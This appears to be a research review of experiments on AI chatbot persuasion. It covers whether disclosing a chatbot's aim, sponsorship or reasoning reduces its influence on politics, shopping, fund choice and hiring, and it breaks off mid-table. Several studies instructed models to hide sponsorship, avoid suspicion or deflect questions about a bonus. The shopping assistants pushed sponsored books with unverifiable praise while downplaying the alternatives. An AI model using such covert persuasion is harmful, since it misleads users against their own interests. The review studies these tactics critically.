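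Another possibility is that people were discounting one-sided evidence, as they should. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the bot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, with little difference between the groups. But accurate claims can still mislead when chosen to support one side.

Suppose researchers have run ten studies of a policy. If the policy works, seven of the studies are favorable, and if it doesn't, four are. A chatbot cites four favorable studies. If it chose four of the ten at random, the chance that all four would be favorable is 35 in 210 if the policy works and 1 in 210 if it doesn't, so the citations multiply the odds that the policy works by 35. If the chatbot deliberately picked favorable studies, it could have found four whether or not the policy works, so the citations provide no evidence about the policy.

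People can judge the reasons in a real argument for themselves, so learning that the arguments were selected should reduce their influence but not eliminate it. The card gave people good grounds to suspect selection. If this explanation is right, a chatbot instructed to report the evidence on both sides could reveal its instructions without the same loss of influence.

Separating these explanations would require showing different groups different cards, such as one that reveals only the aim and another that also reveals the order to hide it. With about 500 people per group, an experiment like this one has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 3.4 points, half of the total drop. If the order to hide the aim accounted for a quarter of the drop, researchers would need about 2,000 people per group for the same chance of detecting it.

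### Warnings that reveal no secret order

Two experiments suggest that persuasion can drop sharply even when a chatbot isn't exposed as dishonest. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used a short general warning that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information," that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning did not include what this particular chatbot would do.

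In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The outcome combined their answers to four attitude questions with their choice of which of two nonprofits should receive $100. The warning reduced the shift toward the chatbot's side by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second study, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some saw the general warning, and others saw a specific version that also said the AI had instructions to persuade them, and in which direction. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. Taken alone, the general warning's effect in this study narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .053).

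Adding the chatbot's actual aim to the general warning made no significant difference. But the data are compatible with a difference of about 3 points in either direction, nearly as large as the effect of the general warning, so the experiment can't establish that the specific disclosure is useless. It also can't show how that disclosure would work alone, because everyone who received it also saw the general warning.

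Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. This is close to the halving in the UK experiment, but it is less certain than the interval implies. When they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, which looks closer to a quarter than a half of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

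The percentage may also be too low. The chatbot argued against most people's starting position, and people who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again. Some of the measured shift would have happened without any persuasion, so the warnings may have removed a larger share of the shift the chatbot caused.

The general warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall. But it may still have been poorly targeted, because people could have seen the same text before talking with a balanced, accurate chatbot. Orchinik and Rand call for future work on reducing the influence of manipulative AI while preserving the benefits of accurate AI.

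*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows that suspicion can also make a chatbot less persuasive when it tries to correct mistakes. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. In a three-round chat, ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Its prompt required it to stay truthful and not invent evidence.

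Before the chat, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other political party and that this might unintentionally bias its answers. Another group read this too, along with information about political donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photo of him with a politician from that party. The researchers used real photos and true statements, choosing those that would make Altman look like an opponent.

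Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the shorter warning and 0.86 with the longer one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned the mistaken view, compared with 22.1% with the longer warning.

Another group read that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts, with no mention of which side the bias favored. This made almost no difference, and a loss of more than about a sixth is unlikely given the data. The notice described an imperfect tool that its makers were trying to improve, whereas Orchinik and Rand's general warning described a machine that someone might have prompted to manipulate the reader. People may discount an AI's arguments when they have reason to think it is working against them or is biased against their side,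 but not just because it makes mistakes. The experiments used different topics and outcomes, though, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

As in the UK experiment, suspicious people argued more. Those who saw the longer warning also wrote more, and there was little evidence that they simply dismissed what the chatbot said. But their willingness to use AI to challenge their opinions again was a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A warning can therefore make people more active in a conversation but less interested in having another, and a count of messages would not show that loss of interest.

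### Revealing only the method

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested the effect of disclosing a chatbot's method when its aim was already fairly obvious. Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which openly argued against an opinion the participant had just stated. In half of the conversations, the model received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

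While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when it had the data than when it didn't. After the disclosure, the advantage was 0.33 points and could have been due to chance. But across all the conversations, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it had the data, and there was no clear sign that this advantage shrank after the disclosure.

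This could mean that knowing about a technique changes what people say about the persuader more than it protects them from being persuaded. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." A change of tone that people can't detect is much harder to argue with than a claim about housing policy.

The evidence for this is weak, however. The disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or familiarity could explain the lower ratings, and 24 people are too few to rule out a substantial loss of influence. The disclosure also did not expose any past dishonesty, because the experimenter said that the chatbot would *now* read participants' signals, and they learned only at the end that it had already been doing so.

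### An adviser with no hidden aim

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the best evidence on an adviser that is open about its aim. In its first study, GPT-4 tried to talk Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Before the conversation, 132 people read that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. Their confidence in the belief fell by 9.1 points out of 100, compared with 10.9 points for 333 people who were not told this.

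Disclosure reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, or about a sixth, after adjusting for initial beliefs. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5, so the data are compatible with no loss. Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of 97% or more that at least half of the effect survived. A loss as large as the UK chatbot's is therefore unlikely, but the experiment was too small to rule it out firmly. Telling another group that they and the AI would debate and try to persuade each other did not detectably reduce the AI's influence either.

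The disclosure was much gentler than the one in the UK, since it was a single sentence with no banner or quoted prompt. The same instructions told participants to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental." Someone who believes both statements may conclude that the AI is arguing against the conspiracy theory because the evidence points that way. That reassurance would have been false for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, because its prompt fixed the conclusion in advance and would have made it argue just as hard for whichever policy the researchers inserted.

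The subject matter differs too. Whether a conspiracy theory is true is a question of fact, and the evidence is often heavily on one side. Selective use of evidence matters less there, because a fair summary would reach the same conclusion. The UK policies involve values and competing evidence, so people lose more by hearing only one side. An honest adviser might therefore lose little persuasiveness by revealing its aim on a factual question, but more on a contested policy, where aiming for a particular answer is itself a reason for doubt.

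On this evidence, an adviser that is open about wanting to persuade probably loses much less influence than one that gives people reason to think its case is slanted. Even the truthful chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment lost about a quarter of its influence because of what people had read about its politics. Showing people its actual instructions might have helped, since they required it to be truthful, but they also told it to choose its arguments and tone to be as persuasive as possible.

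An AI adviser may be able to persuade people without being instructed to. Costello and colleagues gave one version of GPT-4 a prompt to provide accurate information about the evidence on the conspiracy theory, without mentioning persuasion. Belief fell by 11.6 points, about the same as with the persuasive prompt. When they told the model to persuade without using evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. An adviser with the informative prompt could show it to users without revealing any instruction to change their opinions. The researchers did not test this, and because the prompt called the person's belief a conspiracy theory, a believer who read it could conclude that the AI had already taken a side.

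## Shopping and investment chatbots with a disclosed commercial interest

Google extended ads to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting them in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The usual safeguard is a label such as "Sponsored," a simple intent disclosure showing that someone has paid to promote the product. In two experiments from 2026, disclosing a commercial interest had little or no measurable effect, whereas the political chatbot lost about half its influence when people read its instructions.

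### Choosing an eBook

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to pick a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Some used a search engine, and the rest talked with a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

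For each request, the assistant retrieved the five closest matches, and the software made one of the five "sponsored" at random. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone who paid no attention to the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. There were five versions of the task:

- Search: two of the ten results on each page were sponsored and appeared at the top, without a label.
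- Neutral chat: the sponsored book came first in a row of five, with its ordinary catalog description.
- Persuasive chat: the model wrote its own description of each book. Its instructions were to push the sponsored one strongly and never to reveal the sponsorship.
- Persuasive chat with disclosure: the model pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each promoted book.
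- Concealed persuasion: the model had to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion, and to keep its descriptions of all the books about equally long.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
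| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasive chat with disclosure | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a person named as favored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

The 4.4-point difference between search and a neutral chat was small and could be due to chance. Sponsored choices more than doubled when the models were instructed to persuade, with no significant differences between the five models.

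The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points. Compared with the neutral chat, the persuasion effect was 34.4 points without disclosure and 28.7 with it, so 83% of the effect remained. The drop was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that labels are useless. The paper's interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from a drop of 15.2 points, which would be 44% of the chatbot's effect, to a rise of 3.8. The comparison is also flawed because participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The group without disclosure took part in January 2026 and the group with it in February, so they may have differed in other ways.

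The disclosure reached some people, since the share who noticed bias rose from 22.3% to 39.9%. Oddly, 60% of those shown a warning about promotion still reported no bias. They may have skipped the warning, or they may not have thought of a labeled promotion as "bias," the word used in the question. The exit survey had no question about whether they remembered the warning. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

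The models' sales technique makes this plausible. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and much more likely to include praise about the books' reception that could not be verified from the catalog. Outright false claims were rare. The models attached caveats to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions more often, by 42 points. These two habits were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice, but the link may not be causal because the experiment did not control when the models used them.

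A "Sponsored" label gives readers a reason to discount praise for the labeled book, but not to reconsider a book that the model dismissed in half a sentence. The label barely changed the models' behavior, except that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive

Of the three chatbot versions in this experiment that tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, the one that concealed its purpose was the least persuasive. With that version, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% for the version that disclosed its purpose and 61.2% for the ordinary persuasive one.

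The 20.5-point gap between the ordinary persuasive chatbot and the concealed version comes from the additional instruction to avoid suspicion, since both versions kept the sponsorship secret. That instruction made the models drop much of their persuasive technique. The extra length of sponsored descriptions fell from 67 words to 29. The models tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes less often and nearly stopped giving the other books minimal descriptions. Accounting for these and other features of the text shrank the gap to 1.7 points.

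The comparison between the disclosed and concealed chatbots is more reliable than the one between the disclosed and ordinary versions, because it comes from a single study with random assignment. The disclosed chatbot came out 14.8 points ahead. A chatbot that can argue openly for a product may therefore sell more than one that has to look impartial. But the experiment didn't include a labelled chatbot with a milder sales pitch, so it can't separate the effect of the label from that of a harder sell.

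Sellers could still have a reason to conceal. The concealed version raised sponsored choices by almost 14 points over the neutral chat, where the descriptions contained no sales pitch, yet people were not reliably more likely to notice bias. A company that worried more about complaints than about the sales from each conversation might therefore choose the concealed version.

### Learning about the promotion afterward

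After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them the experiment's purpose, identified the sponsored books, and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell from 35.6% to 31.6% overall. It fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasive versions and by 1.2 points in the search version, a drop that could be due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues point out that people who received the sales pitch valued their books about as much as everyone else, and mostly stood by their choice after the debriefing. They take this as evidence of real conviction. But in every version, more than 60% of people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40. Most participants don't seem to have cared much which book they got, so they had little to lose by accepting a suggestion.

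The debriefing had as much effect on people who had seen the labels as on those who hadn't. Of the roughly 155 people in the disclosure group who first kept their book, 23 switched to the dollar. The labels had already given them the chance to learn that the book was sponsored, so something else in the debriefing must have mattered, perhaps the description of the chatbot as a tool for manipulation. Some may have changed their minds just because they were asked again.

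The labels did not clearly make the chatbot less pleasant to use. People rated the experience 4.03 out of 5 with the labels and 4.16 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Both ratings were higher than the 3.85 for search. Everyone used the chatbot only once, so the study can't show whether they would have used it again.

### Ads that stay separate from the answer

Salvi's chatbots built the sales pitch into their recommendations. A company can instead leave the answer unchanged and add an ad to it. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI and Perplexity as examples of this approach. A label should be more useful here, because a reader who skips the labeled ad still gets an unslanted answer.

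Ai and colleagues tested where people would like such ads to appear. Using 258 conversations, they showed people pairs of responses with the same answer and the same ad in different positions. Some ads were labeled "Sponsored" and others were unmarked. Across 18,576 judgments, people tended to dislike positions that made the ad more visible, and labeling it shifted their preference toward the end of the answer. If companies follow that preference, labeled ads will probably get less attention than unlabeled ones.

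These are stated preferences, though. The researchers asked which of two ads people would click if they had to click one, and both ads in a pair were always labeled or always unlabeled, so the study couldn't measure how much a label reduces clicks. A sponsorship label also doesn't tell users why they were shown that particular ad, as a recommendation explanation would.

Ads themselves may not drive people away. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) reports four experiments in which free users preferred a version with ads and full features, and the ads did not reduce how much they searched. Longer ads led to more searching than shorter ones. But the experiments compared ways of paying for the service and did not isolate the effect of telling users about a commercial interest.

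### Two funds, one of them always worse

It is hard to say whether Salvi's shoppers ended up with the wrong book. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a right answer. Each investor received 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods and decided how much of it to put into an index fund every time. The investor then chose between two providers. Both funds tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees:

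- Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value.
- Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value.

An investor who pays in all 100 units each period ends up with about 2.2% more from B than from A whatever the market does, so even someone who hates risk has no reason to choose A. With A, 98 units enter the fund each time and the investor keeps 91% of what they grow to, so each payment is worth 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 units before growth. With B, 94 units enter and the investor keeps 97%, so each payment is worth 94 × 0.97 = 91.18. Growth multiplies both numbers equally. If the index rises in all six periods, the totals are about 1,479 units from A and 1,512 from B. If it falls in all six, they are 376 and 385.

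A is better for payments below about 66.7 units per period, the point at which the two are equal. At 45 units, A gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 and B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.83.

The researchers instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to steer some of the investors toward a fund picked at random. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of test cases, so its bad advice came from the instructions, not from an inability to identify the better fund.

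One group talked with an apparently neutral AI adviser. Another group's chatbot came from "their bank," and these investors read that the participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. That participant earned £2.50 if an investor chose the fund the chatbot promoted, but the instructions did not disclose the amount or which fund earned the bonus. The chatbot was instructed to say, if asked, that it had no information about the bonus's exact amount or structure.

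Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The other groups did as follows:

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

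Subtracting the second column from the first gives the adviser's total influence on people's choices. It was 52.8 points for the neutral chatbot and 54.8 for the bank's, so disclosure did not reduce the influence. Disclosure reduced the harm from bad advice by an estimated 0.8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −7 to 9. Since the neutral chatbot's bad advice had lowered good choices by 29.3 points, disclosure might have removed up to about 30% of the harm, but probably not half.

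The human advisers influenced people less than the chatbots did, although the group with professional advisers was small. All the human advisers had a disclosed interest, so the experiment can't show whether people discount a human's conflict of interest more than a machine's.

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised good choices by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and lowered them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If it promoted each fund equally often, it would lower good choices by about 3 points on average. It would have to promote the better fund more than 55% of the time to help investors overall.

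Bad advice also affected investors who did well without advice. Among people who invested at least 67 units per period, for whom B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted A. This group had higher financial literacy on average, but its success without advice was partly luck. Most people seem to have looked for the lower percentage fee, which favors B. Among those who invested less, for whom A was better, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice.

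The design has two weaknesses. The researchers ran the groups on different days instead of randomly assigning people to them, although adjusting for participants' characteristics barely changed the results. The bank version also introduced the bank's name and the bonus disclosure together. If the name made the financial advice sound more expert, it could have offset some suspicion about the bonus. A group with a bank chatbot and no disclosure would have shown whether it did.

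### Why a disclosed interest had so little effect

The loss was about a sixth for the shopping chatbot, and there was no measurable loss for the bank's chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a loss of half in politics.

Vague wording is an obvious possible explanation, at least for the bank. Suppose its chatbot recommends A over B. An investor who knew that the bank earned a bonus only from A would learn nothing from the recommendation, because the bank would want the chatbot to recommend A even if B were better. But the investors knew only that the bonus depended on their choice, so they could suppose that B paid the bank more and take the recommendation of A as honest advice against the bank's interest.

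Salvi's labels identified the exact book that the chatbot was promoting, yet most of its influence survived, so failing to name the product can't explain both results. Neither the shoppers nor the bank's customers learned how the chatbot would try to influence them, whereas the political card described the method and quoted part of the prompt. Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which mentioned manipulation and selective information, also reduced political persuasion without naming a side. Perhaps people resist more when they know what to watch for, but no experiment here has compared a shopping label with a warning that the chatbot will talk down the alternatives.

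People may also have had little to fall back on. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's case for a policy can return to their earlier opinion, but nobody had an opinion about two invented funds. The evidence on this explanation is thin. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure's effect depended on how much people had supported the policy beforehand, although level of support is not the same as strength of opinion. Greubel's larger investors leaned heavily toward B without advice, and disclosure did not help them stick to it: 47.9% chose B against the bank chatbot's advice, and 48.4% against the neutral one's. But that leaning was a rule of thumb about fees rather than a firm preference. Salvi and colleagues did not record which book people wanted before the chat, so their data can't be used to test the explanation.

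Alternatively, people may have understood the conflict of interest and followed the advice because they thought it was useful anyway. This would be reasonable for many of the shoppers, because they needed help with a catalog of thousands of titles and the sponsored book was always one of the five closest matches to their request. An investor who would otherwise guess might also prefer a biased expert's advice to no advice.

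If the investors had been weighing usefulness in this way, disclosure should have reduced the influence of bad advice more than that of good advice. It did not detectably reduce either. But people can discount bad advice only if they recognize it, and Greubel and colleagues' investors were not good at that. They rated their satisfaction with the bank chatbot at 3.98 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.76 when it promoted the worse one. The data therefore don't show whether disclosure had no detectable effect because the investors thought the advice was useful or because they couldn't check it.

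Checking the chatbot's advice was hard in both experiments, so a suspicious participant had no easy way to act on the suspicion. Comparing the funds takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the chatbot had instructions to answer in three short sentences, avoid formulas and do no calculations unless asked. Most investors sent it a single message. The chatbot could also make a true argument for either fund, because A's charge on each payment is a third of B's and B's percentage fee is a third of A's. In the other experiment, Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online. In a political conversation, by contrast, people can argue from their own values and experience.

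Users who distrust a chatbot can sometimes get a better answer by adding to their prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, after mild encouragement from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The paper itself tested four prompts that users could add to protect themselves. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The study had no human participants, so it is unclear whether a disclosure would lead people to use such a prompt.

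Low stakes could also explain why so few people checked. At the experiment's exchange rate, choosing the worse fund never cost an investor more than about 13 pence. People might examine a disclosed conflict more closely when their own pension is involved, though real fees are harder to compare.

Some of the contrast with politics may come from how the researchers measured influence. An opinion can move partway along a scale, but a shopper has to choose one book. Suppose a chatbot raises someone's rating of a sponsored book from 50 to 80, and the next-best book is at 60. If disclosure halves the chatbot's effect, the sponsored book's rating rises only to 65, but the person still chooses it. Disclosure could weaken persuasion as much as it did in politics and still change far fewer purchases than opinions. People didn't rate every option in either commercial experiment, so this explanation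 remains possible.

Some of the political card's effect may also have come from people penalizing the chatbot for following secret instructions, whereas a "Sponsored" label reveals an ordinary business arrangement that many shoppers probably expect.

Greubel's task could be used to test the two explanations that are easiest to manipulate, vague wording and the difficulty of checking. Researchers could tell some investors exactly which fund pays the bank, give others a fee calculator, and give a third group both. Naming the fund should be enough to protect people if vague wording is the main problem, but it should help mainly those who also have the calculator if the problem is the difficulty of checking.

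## Reasoning shown beside a hiring recommendation

Greubel's investors had little to weigh against the chatbot's advice. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave their 752 participants much more. The participants played hiring managers who had ten past decisions to learn from and who, halfway through, received a fact about each candidate that the AI lacked. The researchers tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning would help participants judge when to overrule it.

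Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave these ratings weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 determined the right decision, so personality fit counted most. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. The researchers had set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second.

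In every round, participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but got no feedback during the study. One group saw the recommendation after a message that the AI was thinking. Another also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation.

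| Outcome | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from first half to second (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Showing reasoning raised agreement with the AI in both halves, although the first-half increase for brief reasoning was not quite statistically significant (p = .053). Chen and colleagues measured reliance, although they call it trust. The second-half increase of about 4 points means a typical person followed the AI in roughly one more decision out of 20. Three lines of argument did not produce reliably more agreement than one, whereas in the older experiment nine arguments persuaded people more than three.

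### Does reasoning crowd out what people know?

Chen and colleagues conclude that it does, because accuracy rose less between the halves for people who saw reasoning. But a smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. If extensive reasoning had raised first-half accuracy by 5 points, a further rise of 15.0 points would have left people who saw it 1.8 points ahead of the group that saw none.

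The paper credits reasoning with "modest accuracy gains" in the first half. However, it plots the accuracy levels without giving the numbers and never compares the groups' accuracy in the second half, which is what an employer would care about.

With only two options, someone who agrees with the AI is right exactly when the AI is right. Extensive reasoning raised first-half agreement by 2.0 points. If all the added agreement was with correct recommendations, accuracy also rose by 2.0 points. It could have risen further only if reasoning also led people to reject more wrong recommendations.

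Assume that it did not, and that the AI was equally accurate for every group. Let *d*₁ be the extensive group's accuracy minus the no-reasoning group's in the first half, and *d*₂ the same difference in the second half. Then

*d*₂ = *d*₁ + 15.0 − 18.2 = *d*₁ − 3.2

Since *d*₁ lies between 0 and 2.0, extensive reasoning lowered second-half accuracy by 1.2 to 3.2 points. The same calculation gives a loss of 0.7 to 2.0 points for brief reasoning.

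So reasoning probably made the second-half decisions worse, but only slightly. The 3.2-point gap has a p-value of .002, which implies a standard error of about 1 point. If second-half accuracy is measured no more precisely than that, a loss of 1.2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. "Crowds out" is also a strong phrase to use when people's accuracy still rose by 15 points once they had the personality rating.

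These figures also don't show that people stopped using what they knew. They may have used the personality rating fully in their first decision and then given the AI too much weight in their second. Better evidence would be how often people switched from a correct first decision to a wrong recommendation. The experiment recorded both decisions, but Chen and colleagues report overall agreement instead of this rate.

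Buck, Knehr and colleagues (2025) studied people's thinking more directly in *Revealing the AI’s Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, where participants gave an AI feedback on how it had classified images. Those who saw explanations engaged more, and their feedback more closely resembled the AI's reasoning. This fits the idea that an explanation can displace a person's own way of looking at a problem, although the participants had no private information to lose.

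### The reasoning had been rewritten

Chen and colleagues found Gemini's original text too long for participants to read in a reasonable time, so they showed them a shorter version, in which a language model had turned the text into three reasons supporting the final decision. They told the model to write "as if you are figuring things out in the moment" instead of explaining a decision already made. They also did not allow it to conclude that the case was difficult to decide.

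In the paper's example, the candidate has an education rating of 1 and an experience rating of 3. The brief text's argument against hiring is that the company had rejected someone with the same experience rating and an education rating of 4. It omits another of the ten past decisions, in which the company hired someone with an education rating of 4 and less experience. The extensive text includes that decision and adds that the candidate doesn't fit that profile either.

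Chen and colleagues had argued that a model's reasoning might help people because it naturally contains self-checks and signs of doubt, but their rewriting removed much of that. The experiment therefore tested the effects of a one-sided rationale in the style of a reasoning trace. The result is still useful because commercial assistants often show something similar, but a raw trace might have different effects.

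Signs of doubt would have been especially useful in the second half. A high personality rating should overturn a narrow rejection more readily than a clear one, so a manager would benefit from knowing how close the AI's decision was.

People may not realize that an explanation can help them in this way. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which an AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap was the reason, the rating was too harsh. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers guided them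 through the logic, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

### Screening real proposals

Effects measured in a simplified task with a known formula may be larger or smaller than those at work. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 submissions should advance. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

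In the 2025 version of the paper, evaluators who had AI recommendations, with or without rationales, were 19% more likely to make the choice the AI recommended than evaluators without AI help. This figure measures the effect of AI advice, not of explanations. Both AI groups made better decisions than the people working alone, but adding rationales did not improve decisions further.

The latest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is more critical of explanations. It reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made evaluators particularly likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, including proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The researchers write that rationales "suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification."

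The explanations seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology firm Okoone, reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI whether or not it explained its recommendations, compared with 54% for people working alone. If those figures are right, the explanations hardly changed the AI's overall influence. They made people more cautious, so people advanced fewer weak proposals but rejected more good ones.

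Whether that is worse depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In the first round of a competition, later judges can still eliminate a weak proposal, but nobody will reconsider a good one that was rejected. A bank screening for fraud might prefer to flag some legitimate transactions rather than miss fraudulent ones.

Rationales did not improve decisions in either version, but the versions differ on whether people with rationales still did better than people with no AI. The claim that explanations cancel the benefit of the advice is therefore less certain. "Good" and "wrong" here mean agreeing or disagreeing with the panel, because no one yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

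### Noticing when an answer is wrong

Neither experiment shows whether reasoning helps people catch a bad answer in a subject they can barely judge. Palod and colleagues asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
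|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

With a trace, people accepted many more of the AI's right answers and the same share of its wrong ones, so their judgments improved. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that traces increased acceptance whether or not the AI was right. Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust," the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, and 41.9% for those who saw a trace.

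The one-sided argument fits the abstract better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The two-sided explanation was the most promising for catching mistakes. On these figures, it led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, so by the break-even formula it helps at any level of AI accuracy.

But each group had only 25 people, and the paper reports no significance tests. If all the judgments were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 13 or 14 points. Judgments by the same person are probably related, which would make the true margin wider. The trace's 14.6-point advantage on right answers is therefore borderline, and the smaller differences could easily be chance.

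A much larger experiment, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit. In it, 559 people worked on ten logic problems of the kind used in US law school admissions. People who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more than people who saw only its answers, but they solved no more problems. Both groups in this comparison used GPT-5, so the summary probably caused the differences in trust and enjoyment.

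People who saw a full trace did worse than those who saw only answers. However, the full traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and people had to press a button to see its final answer. The researchers chose problems on which the two models performed equally, but they could not rule out that the hidden answer or the second model's writing affected the result. All three groups greatly overestimated how well they had done.

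#### Reasoning with deliberate mistakes

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image and a short description of a moral situation, along with an AI's verdict and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In other cases the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

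| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
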